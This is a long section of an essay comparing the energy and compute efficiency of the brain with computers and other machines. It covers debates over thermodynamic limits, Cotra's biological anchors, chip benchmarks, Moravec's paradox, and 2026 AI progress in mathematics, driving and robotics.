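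Cannell next treats the synapse as an analogue multiplier, which multiplies an incoming signal by its synaptic weight and represents the result as the number of charged particles that cross the membrane. If N particles cross independently, their number varies by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. For 8-bit precision, the synapse must distinguish 256 levels, which requires an error below 1/256 and therefore at least 256², or about 65,000, particles. Cannell's fuller calculation gives 100,000, which he notes is about the number of ions that cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event. At roughly 0.1 eV per particle, the brain's synapses would need 0.1 to 1 watt in total.

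Last, he estimates the power that wiring needs. He divides a wire into segments about a nanometre long and assumes that sending a bit through each one takes up to 1 eV. The brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites. If they carry an average of 10 bits a second, they need about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signals.

These minimums add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. He concludes that a brain of this size is within about one order of magnitude of the limit. A smaller machine with shorter wires could be more energy-efficient, by a few orders of magnitude at most.

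AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2021 passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimated that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He reasoned that every short length of a neuron's branches must move thousands of ions across its membrane before the cell can fire again. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky was judging synapses as if they were simple switches.

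### Which of these costs are unavoidable?

In the most direct reply to Cannell, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, LessWrong user DaemonicSigil (2023) argued that none of Cannell's three energy requirements is a law of physics.

The first objection is that although a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, the energy in the barrier does not have to become heat. A machine can recover some of it when it erases the bit, much as a lift can recover energy on its way down. Only kT ln 2 has to be lost, even if the erasure is highly reliable. Cannell answered that conventional computers dissipate all of the bit's energy every time they erase it.

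Erasing a bit with close to Landauer's minimum energy has to be slow, and the equipment that controls the erasure uses energy too. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) examines erasure with control signals that look the same forwards and backwards in time, like the regular tick of a chip's clock. With these signals, the energy lost is well above Landauer's minimum and grows without limit as errors approach zero. Control signals without that symmetry can avoid the extra loss.

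DaemonicSigil also objected that nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue. In an analogue device, each extra bit of precision needs four times as many particles, whereas a digital device can represent an 8-bit number with eight switches. Multiplying two such numbers and then erasing both takes at most 16 bit erasures, or about 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analogue version.

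A synapse's apparent efficiency therefore depends almost entirely on which minimum we compare it with. The table uses the 1.1e-14 joules (about 70,000 eV) from Lennie's figures.

| Minimum for one synaptic event | Energy | What the brain uses, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.0185 eV | 4 million times |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication | 0.32 eV | 200,000 times |
| One reliable bit in a conventional computer | 1 eV | 70,000 times |
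| Analogue 8-bit multiplication | 6,000 eV | 12 times |

Yudkowsky's half a million falls between the first two rows, and Cannell's order of magnitude is close to the last.

Cannell thinks the digital figure is unrealistic because a real digital multiplier consists of many switches joined by wires, all of which lose energy. In the discussion of Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), a commenter asked how a synapse could be near a physical limit when it moves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions to transmit one spike. Cannell replied that besides multiplying, a synapse stores its weight, updates it during learning and amplifies the signal. He argued that artificial networks need about 8 bits per weight to learn well because each weight has to accumulate many small, noisy corrections. The commenter was not persuaded that any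 of this required so many molecules.

The noise in real synapses is another reason for doubt. The response to a single release typically varies by more than 20%, and 25 independent particles would be enough for that precision. At 0.1 eV each, they would need 2.5 eV, and the brain uses about 28,000 times as much. Ions cross the membrane in large batches through a small number of receptors, so 100,000 of them do not provide the precision of 100,000 independent particles. The stored weight may be much more precise than any one response, as Cannell's point about learning requires, but then the brain doesn't have to spend energy on that precision again with every spike.

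### Do wires have to lose energy?

Cannell's estimate for wiring drew the most criticism. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy, and even the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops.

Ordinary wires do lose energy, but Steven Byrnes argues that they could lose far less. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains that chips send signals at about 500 millivolts because their transistors need that much to switch reliably. About 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit down the wire above the noise. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so chips lose

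(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times more than they need to. To avoid this, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter beside each transistor or invent a switch that works at much lower voltages. Researchers have built laboratory versions of some of these devices, but Byrnes doubts that they will reach commercial chips soon.

Another participant tested Cannell's figure against a cable that anyone can buy. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of a thick coaxial cable, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. By Shannon's formula, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore

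0.906 W ÷ (1.6e11 bits/s × 100,000 mm) ≈ 6e-17 joules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's lowest figure was 1e-14, nearly 200 times higher.

Cannell conceded that "fundamental" was a regrettable word for his limit, but pointed out that thick cables, like thick myelinated axons, save energy by taking up space. The thinnest axons use about 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre, and myelinated ones use roughly a twentieth of that, which he says is close to the figure for copper wires on chips. Evolution and engineers reached a similar compromise with different materials, which he takes as evidence that small, dense wiring is hard to improve.

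Byrnes thinks the match is mostly a coincidence, because the loss in a chip's wires depends on the voltage its transistors need. A brain does have to compromise between space and energy, since it has no room for coaxial cable, but this is an engineering constraint that a better switch could change. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, was "much more skeptical" of them after the contest.

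### Computing without erasing

Cannell also agreed, after readers objected to his phrase "thermodynamic efficiency limits", that he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". A conventional computer is irreversible, meaning that it discards information as it works. For instance, adding 2 and 2 leaves only 4, which could also have come from 1 and 3. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to those steps.

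Landauer thought such a machine would be impractical because its memory would fill up with records of old steps. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way out, which Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes:

1. Run the calculation forwards, keeping a record of each step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which clears the record without erasing it.

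This takes about twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 Bennett found a faster version that needs slightly more memory.

Reversible computers still give off some heat because switching a voltage warms the wire, and switching it faster warms it more. Hannah Earley worked out the relationship in 2022. In the simplest case, heat per operation is proportional to speed. A chip that runs at a hundredth of the speed produces a hundredth of the heat per operation, so 100 such chips do as much work per second as one fast chip for a hundredth of the power. Much of the work in AI can be split among many slower chips. Earley co-founded a company, Vaire Computing, which was developing a commercial reversible chip in 2025.

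In a talk, Frank, Shukla and colleagues (2020) reported that nobody knew of any fundamental limit on the efficiency of reversible computers. Michael Frank has worked on them since the 1990s and is now at Vaire too. Cannell expects them to be useful eventually, but he points out that they have to let errors accumulate or use energy to correct them, whereas conventional circuits erase small errors at every step. Reversible computers may also have to be large and very cold.

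The brain is already a slow, parallel machine, but it doesn't get this saving because neurons recover none of the energy that sodium releases as it flows in during a spike.

### A limit on a design

Even for conventional computers, Cannell's figures describe what it takes to reproduce the brain's parts. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* compares his analysis to what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. Such an estimate can be far higher than the useful computation the brain does. For example, a computer might need 1e15 FLOP/s to track the particles of gas in a box, but the gas isn't doing 1e15 useful calculations a second.

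Synapses differ from gas particles because changing their weights changes what an animal can do, so at least some of their multiplications must matter. We don't know how many. Cannell treats this as a question about software. A graphics chip may be capable of 1e15 operations a second whether or not its program uses them well, and he thinks the same is true of the brain. He believes the brain's software is efficient too, but admits that his argument for this is softer and less quantitative.

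The minimum energy assumed per operation also changes the upper limit on the brain's compute. If every synaptic operation needed 6,000 eV, 10 watts could power about 1e16 operations a second, and the top of Carlsmith's range, 1e17 FLOP/s, would be impossible. With the digital minimum of 0.32 eV, the same power would allow 2e20. The lower limit depends on Cannell's assumption of 8-bit analogue precision, so it is too uncertain to narrow Carlsmith's range.

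Cannell's claim is defensible only for a particular design. A machine that is as small as a brain, uses noisy analogue parts and ordinary wires, and performs the same synaptic operations at 8-bit precision might be unable to run on much less than a tenth of the brain's power. In the earlier formula, this means that B / C is small for energy use. The argument doesn't set a lower limit on the energy or the number of operations needed to recognise a face or plan a journey, because a different method might not need most of those synaptic operations.

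## How do evolved organs compare with machines built for the same job?

Knowing a physical limit isn't enough to predict how close engineers will get to it. One way to guess is to compare organs with machines that do the same job, such as pumping blood or collecting sunlight. If the machines usually fall short by a similar factor, that factor might also apply to AI and the brain.

Ajeya Cotra used this reasoning in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report includes a chart of such comparisons, which Cotra credited to Danny Hernandez, working from research by Paul Christiano. That research is probably a set of informal, unsigned notes containing the same comparisons. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reproduces the chart.

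### Nine comparisons

The notes compare how much energy or mass a machine and an organ each need to reach a given level of performance. For some devices, they also compare the payback period, which is the time a device takes to collect or store as much energy as was used to make it.

| Machine | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
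| Camera sensor | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Payback period | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into liquid fuel | Payback period | 100 times worse |
| Machines that move | Energy use | 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | FLOPs per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |

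The author concluded that machines are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that manufacturing adds a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

Some of these entries are very rough. The one for movement has no calculation behind it. The fuel plant's payback time is about 20,000 hours and a liver's is 12, so the ratio is about 1,700, not 100. The camera entry is based on a 2003 sensor that used 10 times as much power as the eye, was 10 times slower and was 100 times less precise. Multiplying these gives 10,000, which assumes that a tenfold loss of speed matters exactly as much as a tenfold increase in power.

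### The kidney in full

A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week. The notes put the average at 170 watts. They allow the kidneys 0.5 watts, because kidneys make up about 0.5% of the body's weight and the whole body uses about 80 watts. The ratio is

170 ÷ 0.5 = 340,

which became 1,000 in the table.

But kidneys use far more energy than their weight suggests. Physiologists usually estimate that they use 7 or 8% of the body's resting energy, or about 6 watts, which reduces the ratio to 28. However, dialysis makes none of the hormones that healthy kidneys do and clears only about a tenth as much waste, so for the same amount of filtering the ratio goes back up to about 280.

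Comparing the energy used in manufacturing gives a different result again. A $15,000 dialysis machine can serve 15 patients, at $1,000 each. The notes convert this price to energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, giving 20,000 kilowatt-hours per patient. That is nearly 80,000 times the energy in a 150-gram kidney, which contains about 225 kilocalories, or 0.26 kilowatt-hours. The author reduced the ratio to about 10,000 because much of the machine's price pays for things like licensing.

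The solar entry also depends heavily on converting money to energy. At $1 per watt, a panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun to generate electricity worth its price, or 4,000 days at 5 hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in half a day, which is 8,000 times faster. However, studies that measure the energy used to make panels usually find that a panel generates that much in one to two years, which cuts the gap to around 1,000 times. The gap shrinks further when lifespan is included. A panel that takes 18 months to generate the energy used to make it and lasts 30 years returns that energy 20 times over. A water plant that takes half a day and lives for 20 days would return it 40 times over, only twice as much as the panel.

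### From organs to forecasts

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains how Cotra estimated the number of operations per second an AI would need to match a person. She started from about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it tenfold to 1e16, reasoning that human designs tend to do worse than nature's. She also relied on a looser comparison between AI systems and animals with similar computing power, such as a StarCraft-playing program and a honeybee. Other parts of the forecast used factors of up to about 1,000. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists the poor record of human designs among the reasons to think AI would need more compute to train than a brain uses while growing up. Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she shared the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

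The weak point of this comparison is that nearly every entry in the table concerns energy or manufacturing cost, while Cotra needed to estimate a number of operations. The fact that an artificial heart draws 20 times as much power as a real one is no reason to expect an AI to need ten times as many FLOPs as a brain, unless something makes engineers fall short of evolution by a similar factor at everything.

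A commenter in the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* suggested that evolution and engineers are both searching for good designs, and that both are probably far from the best ones. How well each does might then depend mainly on how thoroughly it has searched, and much less on the job the design is for. The commenter admitted that this was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense" and that the evidence was thin, but still thought it better than the other ways of forecasting AI.

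The commenter pointed out that if this theory were right, machines should be catching up with biology at similar rates in different fields. The history in the notes doesn't fit that well. A Celeron processor from 2000 performed about 2.5e7 FLOPs per joule, and the V100, released in 2017, performed about 1.7e11, nearly 7,000 times as many. Solar panels took about half a century to become 100 times cheaper, and the camera sensors in the notes barely improved between 2003 and 2008. A similar table from 2000 would have shown computers about two million times worse than the brain, far outside the supposedly typical range.

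Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach. He argued that nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can run on 20 watts, as the brain does, and that the brain's FLOP/s are no better a guide to when it will arrive. Telescopes form images much as eyes do, but differ from them by many orders of magnitude in every way that matters. This is a good reason to distrust any single number from such comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

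Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges the forecast's central estimate of around 2050 to be about twenty years too late. It attributes the error mainly to Cotra's underestimate of progress in algorithms, so the penalty was not the main problem. She expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but it fell by a factor of about 3. At that rate, better algorithms make up for a tenfold penalty in roughly two years.

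### Chips in 2026

The V100 figure is now out of date. In the notes, that chip performs 5e13 FLOP/s on 300 watts and the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts (5e13 FLOPs per joule), which makes the brain 300 times as energy-efficient. The author then reduced the gap to about 30 times, partly because the chip used 16-bit numbers and 8 bits seemed closer to what the brain needs.

NVIDIA's Rubin chip, a successor to the V100 several generations on, is now in full production. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives its power as roughly 1.8 kilowatts. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 of these chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and all other power use.

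| Size of each number | FLOPs per joule, chip alone | FLOPs per joule, whole data centre | Brain's lead over the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.2e12 | 1.6e12 | 23 times |
| 8 bits | 9.7e12 | 7e12 | 5 times |
| 4 bits | 1.9e13 | 1.4e13 | 2.6 times |

These are peak speeds, which chips rarely reach. The V100 estimate in the notes used about 40% of the chip's peak. If Rubin also reached 40%, the brain would be ahead by factors of 56, 13 and 6. Even so, at 16 bits the brain's lead is less than a fifth of what it was over the V100.

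The brain's performance is much less certain. On the brain's 20 watts, Rubin would provide about 1.9e14 FLOP/s at its 8-bit peak. That is well inside the range of estimates for the brain, so we can't say which is more efficient. Rubin is 19 times more efficient if the brain performs 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but the brain is about 500 times more efficient if it performs 1e17.

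*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts synaptic events instead of FLOPs. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 3.5e12 to 3.5e13 synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in the paper's survey fall below that range. At its peak 8-bit and 4-bit speeds, Rubin falls within the range, if one chip operation does as much as one synaptic event.

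The difference in memory is bigger. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest system he surveyed. That system held 288 gigabytes, the same as one Rubin chip. But if Byrnes is right that a person stores at most about 100 gigabytes, one chip has more than enough memory to hold it all.

### Energy per word

People often compare the brain's 20 watts with the hundreds of watts that an AI chip draws. That comparison leaves out how much work each does. Olin-Ammentorp used words as the unit. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses

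20 watts × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

He compared this with public measurements of twelve language models running on NVIDIA chips. Models produce text in fragments called tokens, about two per word. On average, the models used clearly less energy per word than a person.

This depends on serving many users at once, so that they share the energy used to fetch the model's weights from memory. If fetching all the weights once takes k joules and each user's calculations for one token take m, then with b users

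energy per token ≈ m + k/b.

Suppose k is 20 joules and m is 0.2. Text for a single user then takes about 40 joules a word, far more than a person uses. Serving 100 users at once reduces this to 0.8 joules a word, but each user waits longer for the next word. A brain is both quick and efficient while serving only one person. That combination matters a lot for a robot that has to react to what is in front of it.

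The 6 joules also covers seeing, balancing and everything else a brain does during a conversation. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of it because a person can't switch the rest off. That is fair for comparing the energy needed to produce a piece of text, but it overstates the energy that language itself requires.

Writing that needs more thought also uses more energy. If a model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-word answer, it uses about 11 times as much energy per word of the answer, or nearly 9 joules instead of the 0.8 in the example above. A person who takes an hour over 500 careful words uses 144 joules of brain energy on each. For written work that a model can do well, a busy data centre probably uses less energy than a brain.

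### Training is a separate cost

Those figures cover only running a trained model. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years, which is 22 megawatt-hours at 100 watts. Training the largest models in his comparison took thousands of megawatt-hours, and every thousand is as much as about 46 people use by the age of 25.

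However, a company can copy a trained model any number of times. If training took 10 billion watt-hours and the copies went on to write 10 trillion words, training would add only 3.6 joules per word. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day for 50 years after turning 25 says about 300 million words, so the energy used in the first 25 years comes to about 270 joules per word. People learn much more than how to talk while growing up, and they keep learning while they work, whereas developers usually have to train a model again to change what it knows. Still, the energy used in training is a poor argument that brains are more efficient overall, unless the model gets little use.

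### What the comparisons leave out

The table has only nine entries, and the way the author chose them probably biased the result. A replacement organ that is 100 times less efficient than the real one is often useless to a patient, so few companies try to build one and it never gets into the table. The notes include this caveat. They also leave out the liver's many other functions because nobody understands them well enough to copy. So the true gap for organs in general could be larger than the one in the table.

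Starting with organs also favours biology, because evolution has had a very long time to work on every job being compared. Someone who started with machines would soon run out of organisms to compare them with. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of an airliner, which carries hundreds of people across the Pacific at hundreds of miles an hour. No bird could do that, however much energy it used. However, carrier pigeons delivered small messages to single addresses for centuries, a job for which airliners were never any use.

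A machine can also have better parts than an animal but perform worse as a whole. In *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020), the motors and other actuators of small robots delivered on average 4.4 times as much power for their weight as animals' muscles. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports that modern robot actuators also beat muscle on peak turning force, but four-legged robots run much more slowly than animals. It attributes animals' speed to how their body shape, springy tendons and gait work together. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (2026) finds that engineered systems can outdo animals in force, precision and speed but can't yet move as reliably, and attributes this to how engineers control the machines.

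FLOPs per joule likewise rates only a chip's hardware, and the energy a task takes also depends on the software.

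## Is the brain more efficient at seeing and moving than at abstract reasoning?

The brain's software, meaning the methods it uses, may be far better for some tasks than for others. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec noted that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. If selection has had time to refine only the older skills, a machine should need far less compute to match people at reasoning than at perception.

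### From pi to the retina

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, judged that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. He illustrated the advantage at arithmetic with calculations of pi. The longest one by hand, which William Shanks finished in 1873, took several years and reached 707 digits, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer on test for a few months produced more than a billion digits. Moravec's university had two desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only an unreliable machine for picking up the pieces.

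He based his estimate for perception on the retina, whose circuits for detecting edges and motion were the best understood in the nervous system. Computer vision programs needed about 1e9 calculations a second to do the same work at the same speed. He scaled this up to 1e13 calculations a second for the whole brain. By that estimate, the brain of someone who works out one digit a second could do 1e13 calculations for each digit.

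The argument holds only if a skill needs long selection to become efficient. This is plausible, because a mutation with a small advantage can take hundreds of thousands of years to become common. Written mathematics is only a few thousand years old, so selection can have done very little to adapt the brain to it. The waste that selection left in place, B / C in the earlier formula, should therefore be small for seeing and could be very large for algebra.

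Cannell accepts much of this. When a reader of *Brain Efficiency* suggested that the brain might be less efficient at planning and making moral choices than at seeing, he agreed that such multi-step methods are more recent and still changing fast, and that evolution had far more possibilities to search through. He added a note that the essay doesn't argue that this mental software is efficient.

### Ten bits a second

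Deliberate behaviour is also slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated that people act at about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they measured how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, the choice of key counts, but pressing the key slightly harder doesn't, because that doesn't change the text.

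| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 1 bit per character | 0.1 seconds per character | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |

Apart from typing, these are performances by champions. Speaking and reading rates are higher, at around 40 bits a second. The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone in the eye takes in 270 bits a second, so an eye's 6 million cones would take in 1.6 billion.

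In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the figure leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body. A person who crosses rough ground while talking constantly makes small corrections to keep from falling. Comparing the figure with sensory input also exaggerates the gap, because neighbouring cones in the eye receive nearly the same light. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which is over a hundred times less than its cones take in but still a million times more than a typist produces.

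The estimate is therefore best read as the speed of deliberate choice, and it is strikingly low. A single relay neuron in Harris and colleagues' brain slices carried 18 bits a second, more than a fast typist produces. Zheng and Meister suggest that thinking developed from steering through the world, where an animal can follow only one path at a time. If so, we may reason one step at a time because of how old circuits happened to work, even when a problem would allow many steps at once.

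But a low output doesn't prove that the brain wastes operations. A chess player who takes three minutes to choose among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits a second. A perfect player would also produce about 5 bits, and might need an enormous amount of computation to choose the move.

### Mathematics in 2026

Moravec expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" by about 2031. In mathematics, they reached that level by 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in their papers. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved most of the 32.

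The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

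Claude worked with Levent Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an account in which Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute this took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge had access to the company's enormous resources and didn't disclose how much he used.

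There are rough figures for other problems. Binder estimates that the successful attempts on nine of them took an average of 2.7e19 FLOPs each, or about $110 of computing. As a rough lower bound, he assumes that a person would have needed as much time as for an average paper, 0.37 years of full-time research. At 2,000 working hours a year that is 2.7 million seconds, so the machines used

2.7e19 FLOPs ÷ 2.7e6 seconds = 1e13 FLOPs

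for each second of a mathematician's time. That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and a hundredth of his central figure of 1e15. Translating a proof into Lean took far more, 2.3e20 FLOPs on average, which would bring the total to about 1e14 per second.

These figures suggest that machines may already do some research mathematics with less compute than a brain. However, they leave out training and failed attempts, and the companies disclose so little that Binder calls his estimates highly uncertain. If a model fails at nine problems for every one it solves, the compute per solution could be ten times higher. The human figure also leaves out failed attempts, which are common among mathematicians.

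One problem took far more compute. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to break down in a finite time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task by themselves. The agents took 88 hours, and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the Lean version of the proof took another 17.

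Binder estimates that the search for the proof took 6.5e23 FLOPs and cost $2.7 million. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform that many operations in about 90 working years. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's speed, the time varies from less than one working year to 9,000. We therefore can't say whether the machines used more compute than one gifted mathematician would have used. No mathematician had solved the problem in roughly 90 years.

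According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the agents produced 130 billion tokens, or about 65 billion words, to get there. A person talking nonstop at 200 words a minute would need about 620 years to say that much. Binder's figure works out to 1e13 FLOPs per word, while a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 3e14 FLOPs in the time it takes to say one. On these numbers, the agents needed a thirtieth as many operations per word as a person, but they used far more words than anyone could say in a lifetime. Mathematicians presumably avoid most of that search because they have a better sense of what is worth trying.

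### Driving, running and using hands

Driving is a good test of perception, because driverless and human-driven cars have much the same body. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a November 2026 article in Fortune, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

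Yet on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The cars seem to have failed less at seeing and steering than at interpreting a closure or a police roadblock. Moravec considered that kind of common sense hard for machines, as perception is, but unlike perception it hasn't been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

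Robots have also become fast runners. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, one built by the phone maker Honor took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. But these robots ran on a prepared road, which is much easier than running on a forest floor.

Robots have improved more slowly at handling objects. Moravec expected robots that could find and handle most objects to appear between 2000 and 2010. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. Letting them learn from their own practice more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. These results are impressive, but they involve skills like folding a shirt, which most ten-year-olds can do, rather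 than rare ones like research mathematics.

### Explanations other than evolution

AI's strength at mathematics may have more to do with data than with evolution. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 200 words a minute would need about 70,000 years to read that much. By contrast, in November 2025 the robotics company Generalist reported 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, or about 31 years. The internet has a lot of video of people using their hands, but video doesn't record how hard they gripped or which commands their muscles received.

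A computer can also check answers in mathematics, so a model can try a million proofs and learn from the few that work. A robot can't practise as quickly, because someone has to clean up when it drops a glass. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams says this skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

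Robots mastered legs before hands, and the availability of practice explains this order better than Moravec's argument does. Animals have walked for more than 300 million years, while the precise grip that people use for tools is only a few million years old. If older skills were harder to engineer, robots should have mastered hands first. A likely reason they didn't is that walking is easier to simulate. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues took under four minutes to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, by simulating thousands of copies at once. Cloth, food and slippery fingers are much harder to simulate.

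Robots' bodies also limit what they can do. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and most robot hands have very few. Having a person operate a robot helps separate the limits of its body from those of its controller. In 2024 Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn built a two-armed robot on wheels for about $32,000. It cooked a three-course meal with a person guiding its arms. On its own, it learned narrower jobs, such as frying a single shrimp, from about 50 demonstrations each. The same hardware could do much more under human control, so control was a large part of the problem. But people are also slower and clumsier when they work through such a robot than with their bare hands, so better control alone would not have made the robot match a person.

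Another objection is that abstract reasoning may not rely on newly evolved circuits. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading and arithmetic reuse circuits that evolved for recognising objects and judging quantities. In a 2016 study, Marie Amalric and Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and found that advanced mathematics activated areas linked to number and space, but mostly not those for language.

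Chess shows how much an expert's thinking can depend on perception. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in place, and a beginner about 4. The master's advantage came from recognising familiar patterns, since it nearly vanished when the pieces were placed at random. If mathematicians choose promising ideas in a similar way, that part of their work could be as efficient as vision. Moravec's argument would then apply mainly to slow, explicit steps, such as carrying digits or checking a long proof.

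### How much compute the machines used

A machine that does a task well may still use a lot of compute. Moravec's prediction is about compute, so we need to compare the number of operations as well as the results.

| Skill | Machine | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster chess | Pocket Fritz 4 on a 2009 mobile phone | less than 1e9 operations a second |
| Naming objects in photographs | ResNet-152, a 2015 network | 1e10 FLOPs per image |
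| Research mathematics | Models in Binder's estimate | 1e13 FLOPs per second of a mathematician's time |
| Handling household objects | π0, a 2024 robot model, on one graphics card | about 1e14 FLOP/s available |
| Driving | NVIDIA's Thor, a chip for driverless cars | about 1e15 operations a second available |

Chess strongly supports Moravec's view. The phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten, using at least 10,000 times less compute than the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range for a brain. Object recognition is evidence against his view. It is an ancient skill, yet ResNet-152 made slightly fewer mistakes than a trained person on a standard test with a thousand categories. At ten images a second, it would use 1e11 FLOP/s, a hundred times less than Carlsmith's lowest figure. But people coped much better with blurred or distorted pictures, and naming an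 object is only a small part of seeing.

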